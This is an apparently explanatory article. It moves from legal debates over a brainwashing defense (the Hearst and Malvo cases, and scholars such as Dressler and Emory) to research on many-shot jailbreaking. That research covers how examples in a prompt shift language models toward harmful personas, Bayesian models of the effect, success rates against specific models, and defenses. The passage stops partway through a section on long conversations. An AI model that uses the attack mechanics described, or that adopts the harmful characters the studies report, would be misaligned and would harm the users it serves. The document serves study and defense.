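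Emory thinks a defendant acquitted on grounds of brainwashing should have treatment, in an institution if necessary, as many states provide for people acquitted as insane. If she has already gone back to her old beliefs, there may be nothing left to treat. If she still holds her captors' beliefs, she may be dangerous, but confining her until she gives them up would itself be a form of coercive persuasion. At the later trial of the sniper Lee Boyd Malvo, a prosecution psychologist hinted that the defense team had re-educated Malvo just as it claimed his captor had.

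### Dressler's objection

In *Professor Delgado's Brainwashing Defense* (1979), Joshua Dressler warned that the proposal was "courting a determinist legal system", one that excuses people because their choices have causes. According to Ferzan, he thought the defense would excuse both too many people and too few.

His example of excusing too many is a man who kills polluters after someone indoctrinates him into caring about the environment. The outside source of his belief seems no reason to excuse the murder. His example of excusing too few is people who grew up with poverty or abuse, which also give people beliefs and desires they did not choose. If a planted intent excuses the captive, it is hard to see why an intent that grew out of a terrible childhood should not excuse them too. The law does not accept that a cause is an excuse, because every act has causes.

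Delgado could answer the polluter example by narrowing the defense to exclude crimes the defendant thought of himself. The indoctrinators gave the man a concern for nature, but killing was his own idea. Emory's draft of a brainwashing provision similarly requires the defendant to have acted to further the indoctrinator's goals. But when Hearst fired at the sporting goods store, she was alone in a vehicle and nobody had told her to shoot. It is not obvious whether she was carrying out the SLA's program or improvising, and courts applying this requirement would often have to guess.

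Poverty is a more serious problem for the defense. Delgado published a response to Dressler in the same issue of the Minnesota Law Review, and a few years later he urged the law to take seriously a defense for people who had grown up in extreme deprivation. Someone who accepts extending the defense to poverty is consistent, so Dressler's comparison doesn't count against them. But Dressler warned that the defense would spread, and Delgado's later interest suggests that the warning was reasonable.

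One could also object to the comparison because a captor changes his victim on purpose, while poverty has no purpose. This explains why we are angrier at the captor, but it doesn't show that his victim was less able to resist. The difference also doesn't always hold, since some parents deliberately raise their children to steal.

Ferzan cites a better reply from the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who suggested that Hearst should have a defense because she had no "fair chance" to test her new convictions against her other beliefs and then accept or reject them. Most adults from harsh backgrounds have had years to examine what they learned as children, whereas Hearst had ten weeks and spent most of them in a closet. On this view the excuse would weaken over time, so it would apply better to the Hibernia robbery than to anything she did in the summer of 1975.

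Ferzan is not persuaded that Hearst's beliefs were less her own than those of her comrades. One comrade, Angela DeAngelis, had been a head cheerleader in New Jersey before college, street theater and new friends in California gradually led her to the SLA. Ferzan asks why DeAngelis's beliefs were any more her own than Hearst's. In one sense they were not, since both women got their politics from other people. But DeAngelis could have gone home at any stage, while Hearst had been shut in a closet. Hearst had less opportunity to think otherwise, and that can matter a great deal even if it doesn't settle whether her beliefs were really her own.

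### From ownership to opportunity

In *Conceptualizing Coercive Indoctrination in Moral and Legal Philosophy* (2022), Evan Tiffany argues that a brainwashed defendant is at least partly excused because she did not know her act was morally wrong, and that she is excused for not knowing because coercion or manipulation took away a fair opportunity to find out.

This avoids much of Dressler's objection because it does not excuse people merely for having beliefs with outside causes. It also answers part of the question about poverty. Poverty by itself would not qualify, because most poor people have plenty of opportunity to learn that robbery is wrong. Paul Robinson, another criminal law scholar, draws a similar line in *Are We Responsible for Who We Are?* (2011). He thinks a "rotten social background" would not normally be enough, but could be in particular cases, if it forced on someone beliefs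 and values that drove him to the offense and that he could not reasonably have resisted. Captivity and childhood then fall under one rule, though captives will satisfy it more often. Dressler was right that the two could not be kept apart in principle, but the rule excuses far fewer people than he feared.

The weak point is the claim that the convert did not know the act was wrong. Hearst had grown up knowing that armed robbery was wrong, and ten weeks with the SLA could not have erased that knowledge. At most, her captors persuaded her that the revolution outweighed the wrong. That looks more like bad moral judgment than ignorance, and political criminals who were never captives make the same judgment. Tiffany has to count the captive's bad judgment as blameless ignorance. This may be right, but it goes somewhat beyond what courts now accept as ignorance.

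### Using the insanity defense

Emory would rather fit brainwashing into insanity than into duress. Unlike duress, an insanity defense would not depend on when the coercion ended, as long as the defendant was still brainwashed when she committed the crime. Emory's draft provision would excuse a defendant who was pursuing an indoctrinator's goals if a mental disease produced by the indoctrinator left her without substantial capacity to appreciate that her conduct was wrong.

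The answer then depends on what counts as a mental disease. The American Psychiatric Association has proposed a strict definition that requires the condition to grossly impair a person's understanding of reality. Emory concedes that brainwashing probably would not meet it and prefers a definition from a Washington appeals court, which covers any abnormal condition of the mind that substantially affects mental or emotional processes and impairs control of behavior. Brainwashing might well meet this looser definition, but so might rage or infatuation.

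Emory also argues that since psychiatrists recognize Stockholm syndrome, the attachment some hostages form to their captors, they should recognize brainwashing as a disease too. This inference is weak because a hostage can grow fond of a bank robber without losing any ability to tell right from wrong.

A deeper problem is that Emory's proposal is inconsistent about what the defendant must fail to appreciate. Emory says that a brainwashed person "thinks he is doing the right thing", which is a claim about morality, but the same article argues that "wrong" in the insanity test should mean legally wrong. A convinced revolutionary knows that the law forbids bank robbery, which is why she wears a disguise and runs from the police. By Emory's standard, she would be sane. The proposal works only if "wrong" means morally wrong, and then the test has to distinguish her from terrorists who hold the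 same convictions but were never captives.

### Three reasons to excuse anyone

In *Brainwashing as a Criminal Law Defence*, Alldridge (1984) asks why the law excuses anyone and finds support for a brainwashing excuse in three theories, one based on deterrence, one on voluntary action and one on character.

On the deterrence theory, punishment is pointless where it cannot deter. A thoroughly converted defendant may not care about prison. But an ordinary fanatic may not care either, and nobody wants to excuse people for being too committed to deter. The threat of prison might also persuade a recent convert who still has doubts to leave.

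Under the theory of voluntary action, the state has no moral license to punish people for what they did not do voluntarily. Whether this covers the convert depends on what "voluntarily" means. If it means acting as she wants to act, she acted voluntarily. If it means acting on wants she was free to acquire or refuse, she may not have, but this restates Delgado's claim and has the same problem with childhood.

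The character theory excuses people when we cannot infer anything about their character from what they did. It suits brainwashing best, because the crime seems to reveal more about the captors' aims than about the prisoner's character. Ferzan rejects the theory on general grounds, since a sober accountant who embezzles once is acting out of character and is still guilty. The theory would also have been hard to apply at Hearst's trial. The prosecution's psychiatrist claimed that her rebellious character explained why she joined the SLA, so a jury would have had to decide what she was really like, which the experts could not agree on.

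### A different person in the dock

Alldridge's article goes further and suggests that the person who committed the crime while brainwashed is "not properly regarded as the same person" as the one who later returns to normal. Ferzan separates this from Delgado's question, which is whether Tania is responsible for beliefs she did not choose. Delgado's question applies if Hearst became Tania and stayed Tania. If Tania turned back into Hearst, the issue is whether the woman in court committed the crime at all.

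The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known account of what makes someone the same person over time. He thought that only psychological links matter, such as memories, intentions and beliefs that last from one day to the next. As a rough rule, a person today is the same as a person yesterday if at least half the usual number of direct links hold between them. Over longer periods the links form overlapping chains, and few direct ones may remain. Parfit concluded that a convict who is only weakly connected to himself at the time of the crime deserves less punishment.

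Ferzan adds a second test, developed from work by the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, because counting links is not enough. A man may change in almost every respect but keep the cruelty that led to his crime, or he may lose only that cruelty. So the court should first ask whether enough links remain for him to be the same person, and then whether the traits that make him deserve punishment have survived.

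Judged by the number of psychological links between them, Hearst and Tania were plainly the same person, since Hearst remembered everything and little time had passed. Ferzan finds evidence both ways on whether Hearst's traits survived. Hearst's mother said of the kidnappers, "I think they killed Patty", while her father was not surprised by her politics because "she's always been a rebel".

Ferzan argues that the worry about criminals escaping punishment by changing their personalities concerns consequences and does not show that the changed person deserves to suffer. A more awkward problem for anyone who wants a brainwashing defense is that the identity excuse does not depend on how the defendant became a criminal. Kathy Soliah, who joined Hearst's group after the Los Angeles fire, lived quietly in Minnesota for two decades before her arrest. Her claim to be a different person is stronger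 than Hearst's, although nobody had kidnapped her. A captive whose conversion lasted would have no identity excuse, so the more successful her captors were, the more she would be punished. That seems backward if the wrong done to her is the reason for leniency.

### Malvo

The most prominent attempt to use brainwashing as a defense after Hearst was Lee Boyd Malvo's, in Virginia in 2003. Malvo was a Jamaican boy of about fifteen whose mother had left him when John Allen Muhammad, an Army veteran, took him in. In October 2002, when Malvo was 17, the two shot 13 people around Washington, D.C., from the trunk of a car, killing ten.

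Malvo's lawyers pleaded insanity. According to Emory, their experts testified that Muhammad had isolated him, controlled his food and sleep, trained him with rifles, shown him violent videos and told him that a race war was coming. They diagnosed a dissociative disorder and compared him to a child soldier. The prosecution argued that he had stayed with Muhammad by choice and that the indoctrination was too brief to have disabled him. It also argued that he knew the killings were wrong, because he had sometimes objected to Muhammad's plans and had thought of suicide.

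The defense's evidence illustrates Dressler's difficulty. In PsychiatryOnline's *Expert Witness Describes Making of a Serial Killer* (2004), the defense psychiatrist Diane Schetky said that abuse, neglect and the lack of a father had made Malvo susceptible to Muhammad's techniques. No American court excuses murder because of a bad childhood alone. But if Malvo's childhood helped the brainwashing work, as Schetky said, a jury that accepted the defense would have been excusing him partly because of his childhood.

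On December 18, 2003, the jury convicted him of terrorism and capital murder. Emory thinks the defense might have succeeded without the evidence of his reluctance, but that is doubtful, because jurors rarely accept insanity pleas even from people with obvious delusions. By Emory's figures, lawyers raise insanity in fewer than one percent of criminal cases and win about a quarter of those.

But Malvo's insanity plea may not have been meant to win an acquittal. Cassel (2003), in *The Strategy Behind Raising a Weak Insanity Defense in the Malvo Case*, called the evidence of insanity thin but the plea smart, because it might help him avoid the death penalty. The plea let jurors hear about Muhammad's hold over Malvo before they chose a sentence, and they gave him life in prison. In 2022 Maryland's highest court ordered a new sentencing for Malvo's crimes in that state because of his age when he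 committed them. The law has an established way to take a defendant's youth into account, but not indoctrination.

Other courts have been blunter. In *Oswald v. Bertrand* (2004), a case from Wisconsin, a son said that his father had brainwashed him into taking part in a murder. The federal appeals court said that a rule about conspirators barred the claim if brainwashing was a form of coercion, and that the law probably did not recognize brainwashing as a separate defense. It also said that no jury was likely to believe brainwashing had left him unable to form an intent to kill.

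### Fishman and the quarrel over the science

A defendant who wants to plead brainwashing also has to get expert testimony admitted. In *United States v. Fishman* (1990), Steven Fishman, charged with mail fraud, said that the Church of Scientology had manipulated him into it over years. His proposed experts included Margaret Singer, who had worked with West on Hearst's defense. At that time, federal courts generally admitted a scientific theory only if specialists in the field accepted it. The judge recognized that the theory of coercive persuasion was based on research on prisoners in Korea, but excluded testimony that extended it to religious groups.

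Two years earlier, the California Supreme Court had been more receptive to the idea of brainwashing. Former members of the Unification Church, the group that Eileen Barker studied, had sued it for deceiving them. The judges noted that some respected authorities thought brainwashing real and "remarkably effective", and cited Lifton and Schein. In 1987, the American Psychological Association had declined to endorse a report on cult persuasion from a task force that Singer led.

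Singer's critics argue that experts like her relied on the prestige of Lifton and Schein's work but drew their conclusions from a different theory. Anthony and Robbins (2004), in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*, say that Lifton and Schein never described a process that overpowers a passive victim regardless of his prior disposition. That idea came from Edward Hunter, the journalist who popularized the word "brainwashing". They also cite Hinkle and Wolff, who concluded that the prisoners in Korea who went beyond compliance and accepted their captors' ideas had already been somewhat sympathetic. They think the quarrel over cults is really about religious values, and that scientific language hides a dislike of ecstatic or unconventional faiths.

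The psychiatrists Lunde and Sigal (1987) also raised a simpler objection in *Psychiatric Testimony in "Cult" Litigation*. People were suing groups they had joined voluntarily, claiming that "psychological captivity" had harmed them as much as a kidnapping would. Lunde and Sigal thought the two situations were fundamentally different.

Supporters of the theory answer that coercive persuasion does not depend on physical confinement. Singer wrote in 1994 that the programs of modern cults could bind people more powerfully than a gun to the head. Others say that the critics attack an exaggerated version of the theory. They argue that coercive persuasion makes people stop examining what they hear, and that it can do so without destroying free will.

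The critics have the stronger argument about Lifton and Schein, because coercive persuasion, as Schein defined it, requires that people cannot leave. Barker's figures also count against Singer's claim, at least for recruiting, since about nine in ten workshop guests did not join for even a week or so. They count less against Fishman, who was describing a group's hold on long-standing members. The supporters' milder version may well be true, but it would not help a defendant much. If she stopped thinking critically but kept her free will, a prosecutor will say that she could have started thinking critically again.

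*Fishman* does not decide what should happen to a real captive. Hearst had spent 57 days in closets, which nobody claimed of Fishman, and the judge in her case had let the jury hear West, Orne and Lifton. The test of general acceptance has also changed since *Fishman*. In 1993 the Supreme Court told federal judges to look more broadly at whether an expert's methods are reliable, including whether anyone can test them. Judges can now admit theories that are new but sound. A method like West's would do badly under this test, because it took both Hearst's complaints about the SLA and her failure to complain as signs of the same thing.

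### A lighter sentence instead

Many of the objections above are to acquittal. They are much weaker against a reduced sentence, because a judge can reduce a sentence by degrees without deciding whether the defendant's intention was really hers. In *Should American Criminal Law Recognize Coercive Indoctrination as a Mitigating Factor?*, Ken Levy (2026) finds that courts still rarely recognize indoctrination. Levy agrees that it is seldom a full excuse, because the offender typically knew better. But Levy argues that she is less to blame for the crime, because coercively planted beliefs compete with that knowledge and she is less responsible for acquiring them than if she had adopted them freely.

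Partial mitigation seems the most defensible position, since it does not require the captive to have forgotten that robbery is wrong. Nobody has a way to measure how much less she is to blame, but judges already face that question with defendants who were young, drunk or under someone's influence. Dressler was also sympathetic to this position, and the Model Penal Code's list of reasons for sparing a murderer's life included having acted "under the domination of another person".

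Emory objects that mitigation gives the defense too little weight, and cites polls as evidence that the public thought Hearst blameless. About 90 percent of people thought her guilty and deserving of prison before the details of her captivity came out, and afterward nearly half favored parole or a pardon. But parole and pardons are for people who have been convicted. The polls suggest that many Americans wanted her out of prison early, which a lighter sentence would also have achieved.

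## How many examples in a prompt change a model's behavior?

Nobody could measure how far the SLA had changed Patty Hearst by the day of the robbery. Researchers can measure this kind of change in a language model by adding examples to its context one at a time, asking the same question after each, and then starting again with an empty context. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) reported in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that enough examples of unwanted conduct in a prompt can override a model's safety training. Some models change after about six examples, while another barely changed after 128.

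### Examples as evidence about a character

A language model learns from text by many kinds of speakers, so predicting the next words well depends partly on inferring who is speaking. If a character in a script has already given forty callous answers, the forty-first will probably be callous too. Assistant training makes one character, the helpful assistant, by far the most likely at the start of a conversation, but the model can still produce other characters if the context points to them.

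*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) expresses this idea as a formula using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The paper uses "belief" as a technical term for the probability that a model assigns to a character.

Let *c* be a character, such as a psychopath, and let *c*′ be everything else, including the usual assistant. Let *x* be the context. The odds of the character are o(*c* | *x*) = p(*c* | *x*) / p(*c*′ | *x*), so odds of 1 mean that the two are equally likely. Bayes' rule is simplest with the logarithm of the odds, because the evidence is then just a number to add to the starting value. The formula is

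log o(*c* | *x*) = *a*·*m* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

*N* is the number of examples in the context, all consistent with the character. The prior, *b*, is the log-odds of the character before the model processes any examples, and safety training makes it strongly negative for a psychopath. *γ* measures how much evidence the examples carry. *α*, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how quickly the evidence added by each further example shrinks.

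The term *a*·*m* represents activation steering, in which researchers push the numbers a model computes internally in a chosen direction. *m* is the strength of the push and *a* is how strongly the model responds to it. Someone who can only type a prompt cannot steer activations, so *m* is 0 and the term disappears. The probability of the character is then 1 / (1 + e^(−log o)).

Earlier studies had found that a model's error in predicting successive examples falls as a power law, with the *n*th example adding about *A*/*n*^*α* to the evidence. Over *N* examples, this adds up to roughly *γN*^(1−*α*), where *γ* is the constant *A*/(1−*α*). When *α* is one half, for instance, the evidence grows as the square root of *N*, rather than in proportion to *N* as it would if every example counted equally.

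The log-odds rise smoothly, but the behavior can change abruptly, because equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in probability. Going from −6 to −4 raises the probability from about 0.2% to 2%, which few users would notice. Going from −1 to +1 raises it from 27% to 73%. A model can therefore seem unaffected by many examples and then change over a few more, even though no single example was decisive.

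### An invented example

Suppose the prior log-odds of some unwanted character are −6, *γ* is 1 and *α* is one half, with no steering. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Examples (*N*) | Evidence (√*N*) | Log-odds | Probability of the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | 2% |
| 16 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 8 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 98% |

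The first 16 examples raise the probability by 12 points, the next 20 by 38, and the last 36 by 10. The character becomes more likely than not once the evidence outweighs the prior. With no steering, the two balance at *N*\* = (−*b*/*γ*)^(1/(1−*α*)) examples, which here is 6² = 36.

A developer could make this model safer in two ways. More training might lower the prior to −8, so that the character starts at about 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 400, which moves the crossing point from 36 examples to 64. Or training might halve *γ*, so that each example carries half as much evidence, which moves the crossing point to 144. Lowering the prior delays the change but can't prevent it, because enough examples will always outweigh the prior. Only a *γ* of zero would stop the examples from having any effect. Much of the disagreement over defenses is about whether training can change *γ* or only the prior.

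### How well the formula fits real models

Bigelow and colleagues asked models whether a statement was something they would say, using 1,000 such questions for each character. "Yes" fitted the character in half of the questions and "no" in the other half, so a model could not match the character by always agreeing. Before the test question, the context held between 0 and 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted the character. For each number of examples, the researchers averaged the probability that the model gave to the fitting answer over 100 random contexts.

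The five characters were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who thinks life has no meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. It did about as well for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. It also worked on a task unrelated to character, in which the examples taught the model to swap the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on financial news.

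The fitted curves have the same shape as the invented one, with a slow start, a steep middle around 50% and a plateau. Llama-3.1-70B began to match a character after a few examples, much sooner than the smaller models. Models needed substantially more examples to follow the swapped labels than to match the characters.

The high correlations are partly a result of how the researchers ran the test. They fitted the four constants *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α* separately for each model and character, then predicted results at steering strengths they had left out of the fitting, most of which lay between strengths they had used. This doesn't show that someone could test a model on ten examples and predict what it will do after a hundred. The researchers also chose characters that they expected a model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples. The formula describes averages, so it can't predict what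 a model will do in a particular conversation.

The steering results are better evidence for the theory than the curve alone, since many formulas produce an S-shaped curve. Steering the model toward a character shifted the whole curve so that fewer examples were enough, and steering it away meant more were needed. The effects of steering and examples added up in log-odds, as the formula requires. This held only for moderate steering, because very strong steering disrupted the model's behavior and its answers drifted toward chance.

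### Power laws and Bayesian laws

Anil and colleagues had described the effect of examples with a power law, without a theory of characters. They measured the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives an unwanted answer. This is 0 for a certain answer and about 4.6 for one with a probability of 1%. After *n* examples it is roughly *C*·*n*^(−*α*) plus a constant. When the constant is small, it falls along a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The height of the line shows how resistant the model is at the start, and the slope shows how quickly examples reduce that resistance.

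The formula of Bigelow and colleagues is largely compatible with this law. Its discount comes from the power law, which they assumed rather than derived. They added an interpretable prior and a prediction of the point at which the model's behavior will shift.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a law from Bayes' rule without that assumption. It treats the model as weighing two explanations of the examples, one on which the behavior is expected and one on which it is not. After *n* examples, the log-odds of the explanation that fits are

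log(*ρ*⁺/*ρ*⁻) + *K*·*n*·log(*P*⁺/*P*⁻)

*ρ*⁺ and *ρ*⁻ are the priors of the two explanations, *P*⁺ and *P*⁻ are the probabilities of a typical example under each, and *K* measures how much the model learns from each example. The evidence grows in proportion to *n*, so later examples count as much as earlier ones.

Arora and colleagues compared this Bayesian law with the power law and two other curves. On small models that they had trained on artificial data, they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law had the smallest error, 0.049 of the average value, against 0.062 for the power law. On seven real models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, the average errors were nearly the same, and most differences were not statistically significant. They concluded that a Bayesian reading is compatible with how real models behave, but did not claim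 to have shown that models are Bayesian.

They also compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The training made the model less likely to give harmful answers before it saw any examples, but with enough examples it still gave them. Similarly, when Anil and colleagues trained models to resist, the line on their graph rose but its slope didn't change. If this holds generally, safety training makes an unwanted character less likely at the start but does little to stop a model from picking it up from examples.

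In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give another account of what happens inside the model. They took a harmful question that two small models refuse and recorded each model's internal representation of it as they added up to 16 harmful examples to the prompt. The representation moved step by step from the region where harmful questions normally lie to the region of harmless ones. They argue that the examples act like a brief round of further training on the same material, without changing the weights.

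They call the two processes equivalent, but their derivation relies on approximations that hold only for small changes, so it is safer to call them similar. Their account also fits the Bayesian one quite well. If a model represents a character as a direction in its internal numbers, as Bigelow and colleagues assume, steadily rising log-odds would look like steady movement along that direction.

### Mixed examples

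When every example shows a harmful request being answered, a model might learn to answer harmful requests, or just to answer every request. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated these possibilities by mixing in examples of helpful answers to harmless requests. They tested four models on 1,404 harmful requests, using 4 to 128 examples and two random selections of examples for each request. An automatic judge counted the refusals.

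The mixture of harmful and harmless examples mattered in all four models. If the models had simply learned to answer everything, only the total number of examples would have mattered. Harmful examples pushed three of the models much further toward harmful answers than harmless ones did. The difference was slight in the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which kept refusing most harmful requests whatever examples the context contained.

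The effect of adding harmless examples differed between models. In OLMo-3.1-32B it was too small to distinguish from zero. Bayes' rule would predict this if the harmful character and the ordinary assistant both answer harmless questions, because an example that both would produce is no evidence for either. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, harmless examples lowered the odds of a harmful answer, and by Dai and Patel's fitted equation, 32 of them cut the odds roughly in half. Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant, which refuses harmful requests. In GPT-OSS-20B, 32 harmless examples would raise the odds by about 12%, but from a low level.

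OLMo's developers have published versions of the model from different stages of its training, so Dai and Patel could see when the harmless examples stopped mattering. In the version trained only to imitate good answers, harmless examples made harmful answers more likely. The effect was gone after the next stage, preference optimization, in which a model trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other. So for this model, preference optimization changed how it responded to examples, not only how it behaved without them. Other developers rarely release these intermediate versions, so it is hard to know whether the result holds for other models.

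Later examples also had more influence than earlier ones. Rearranging the same examples changed the rate of harmful answers by about 35 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B, 19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 13 in OLMo. Bigelow and colleagues' formula cannot account for this because it only counts examples.

Models also picked up habits unrelated to harm. When every example answer began with the word "Answer:", Llama-3.1-8B used it in 87% of its refusals. Gemma-4-31B almost never copied an opening phrase when it refused but often did when it complied, so refusing seems to override whatever else it learned from the examples.

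### Harmless facts that change a character

The examples need not show any bad conduct. On the forum LessWrong, Berczi, Kim and colleagues describe filling a model's context with short questions and true, innocuous answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favorite music. They then asked the model who it was, and separately asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored these answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fit a safe assistant.

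Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time after about six facts and nearly always after 15. Its average score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 after roughly ten facts, and to between 20 and 30 after 32. GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler almost as readily, but its score stayed between 70 and 80. GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant. The change of identity followed the S-shaped curve described by Bigelow and colleagues.

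The evidence that the whole character changed is weaker than these scores suggest. The test had only five unrelated questions, and some of them, like the one about ruling the world, invite a dictator's answer. On a wider set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell from about 91 to 74. In the researchers' early findings, some answers acknowledged the imitation and others did not, so part of the effect may be closer to acting a role.

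Facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds had essentially no such effect, even with 90 of them. This fits the idea that examples select a character the model already learned in training, since Hitler's biography points to one famous man and a list of birds doesn't suggest anyone in particular. How easily a model takes on a character also depends on the character. GPT-4.1 was less affected by Hitler's biography than Llama, but was far quicker to play the killer robot from the film *The Terminator*.

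Berczi and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They trained GPT-4.1 on the same facts until it called itself Hitler, then filled its context with answers by an ordinary AI assistant. These answers recovered 68% of the lost score when the model had been trained for two rounds, and 14% when it had been trained for five. Context undid less of the change when the model had been trained for longer, as one would expect if training sets the prior and the context has to outweigh it.

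### Defenses

According to Rylan Schaeffer, a coauthor of the 2024 study, training models to resist the attack only raised the number of examples needed, while modifying the prompt before the model processed it worked better and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Schaeffer also notes that models often learn from harmless examples by the same power law. This is a reason to expect a trade-off, since stopping a model from learning from its context would also remove a very useful ability.

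In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), Ackerman and Panickssery found that training could do better than this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were ordinary, and in others the assistant answered properly after a long run of bad examples. When the prompt contained 48 examples of harmful answers, the original model replied appropriately about 55% of the time and the retrained model 98% of the time. In a test where the examples showed the assistant insulting the user, retraining raised the rate of appropriate replies from about 4% to at least 97%.

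They also tested input cleaning, which removes markers that could make a user's text look like the model's own earlier replies. Cleaning alone was enough against the harmful answers but not against the insults. Unlike in the 2024 study, retraining flattened the slope, so further examples had much less effect. In the Bayesian formula, retraining seems to have reduced *γ* as well as the prior.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference partly to including cleaned text in their training data. They also suspect that a model this small sometimes resisted cleaned prompts only because it could not follow their format. The model's context was too short to test hundreds of examples, and they estimated that on one set of questions the retrained model would start to fail at about 256. Retraining had only minor drawbacks. The retrained model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and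 learned a number puzzle from examples just as well, though AI judges preferred the original's style in ordinary conversation.

Chen and colleagues added a single fixed example of a refusal to the end of every input, without changing the model's weights. With 32 harmful examples in the context, the attack's success rate fell from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The protection held up to 256 examples on the models they tested at that length, and refusals of harmless requests hardly increased.

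One example can outweigh 256, which is surprising because a single refusal would make little difference if every example counted about the same. The position of the refusal seems to explain much of the result, because it reduced Llama's rate only to 58% at the start of the context and to 42.5% in the middle. This agrees with Dai and Patel's finding that later examples have more influence. The defense adds only one example to the prompt, but an attacker who knows that the same refusal is always there might find a way around it.

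By contrast, protective instructions at the start of a context can lose influence as the text after them grows. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, put long stretches of public-domain books between such instructions and a harmful request. As the text grew longer, the instructions protected the small model Qwen3.5-4B less and less, until it did worse than with no instructions. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that even a few examples affect two kinds of protective instructions differently.

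Lowet and Kurzeja's alternative is an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on stories and advice that show good conduct. It acts on every word the model processes, and its protection held at every length they tried. At full strength, their adapters raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. They did not test the adapter against large numbers of examples, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that it would work there.

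Newer models are not always safer against examples. Among the four models Dai and Patel tested, harmful examples greatly changed the behavior of Gemma-4-31B, released in 2026, while GPT-OSS-20B, from 2025, resisted them. None of these studies tested the strongest closed models of late 2026. The older GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in to 32 examples only about one time in ten, even without the added refusal. They were much less resistant when an attacker adapted over several turns of conversation. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave in 89% of the time.

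## How do long conversations change a model?

An attacker who uses many-shot prompting chooses every example in the context to bring out one behavior. In an ordinary conversation nobody plans the context, and the model writes about half of it, so each of its replies influences the next. The model's behavior can change when a user presses it to change its answers, and also when a user just talks to it for a long time.

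### Measuring a change of belief

Geng and colleagues tested both cases by comparing a model's answers before and after a task that filled its context. To test deliberate pressure, they had the model talk with another model for ten rounds. The two either debated from opposite sides, or one tried to persuade the other with a set technique, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy. To test unintended change, they had the model read long documents or research a subject on the web.

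To report its beliefs, the model chose between two opposing statements or rated its agreement from 0 to 100. To test its actions, the study had it complete a task by choosing among tools that each implied a position. For example, a supporter of veganism would probably pick a vegan restaurant. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged which position each action implied.

A "shift" is any answer that differs from the one given before the task. GPT-5's figure of 54.7% is the share of its choices that it reversed after a debate, not how far its views moved. On the 0-to-100 scale, its ratings moved an average of 29 points away from its starting view.

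When one model tries to change another's first answer, any reversal is a move in the direction argued for. The same is true of a debate, provided each model defended the side it started on. But that direction wasn't always a bad one. Half of the debate questions were moral dilemmas, and the other half were requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused these, and its refusals tended to persuade the other model that the request might be harmful. Some of the shifts were therefore toward more caution, so the 54.7% figure doesn't measure how much safety training GPT-5 lost.

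Some answers would also have changed by chance, because a model picks its words partly at random. In *AMEL* (2026), an experiment on how earlier judgments in a conversation affect later ones, models answered each simple yes-or-no question ten times with no earlier conversation. About 96% of the answers matched the model's most common answer, so two answers to the same question would differ at most about 8% of the time. If Geng's models were similarly consistent, chance could explain the smallest shifts but not the large ones.

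### Arguments from another model

The table gives the share of stated choices and of actions that changed, after ten rounds of debate and after reading.

| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: actions | Reading: stated | Reading: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
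| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

GPT-5 reversed its choices more often when the other model only tried to persuade it and had no side of its own to defend. It then reversed 61% to 73% of its choices, depending on the technique, and facts worked best. The technique made almost no difference for GPT-OSS-120B.

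A model's stated views and its actions can change by different amounts. Claude Sonnet 4 changed only a quarter of its stated choices after a debate but 40% of its actions, while DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its stated choices far more often than its actions. In GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, most of the change in stated views came in the first few rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on, so only asking a model its opinion early in a conversation would miss much of the effect.

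Geng and colleagues took their second measurement immediately after the task. They left open whether the change would fade if the same conversation moved on to something else.

### Pressure from a user

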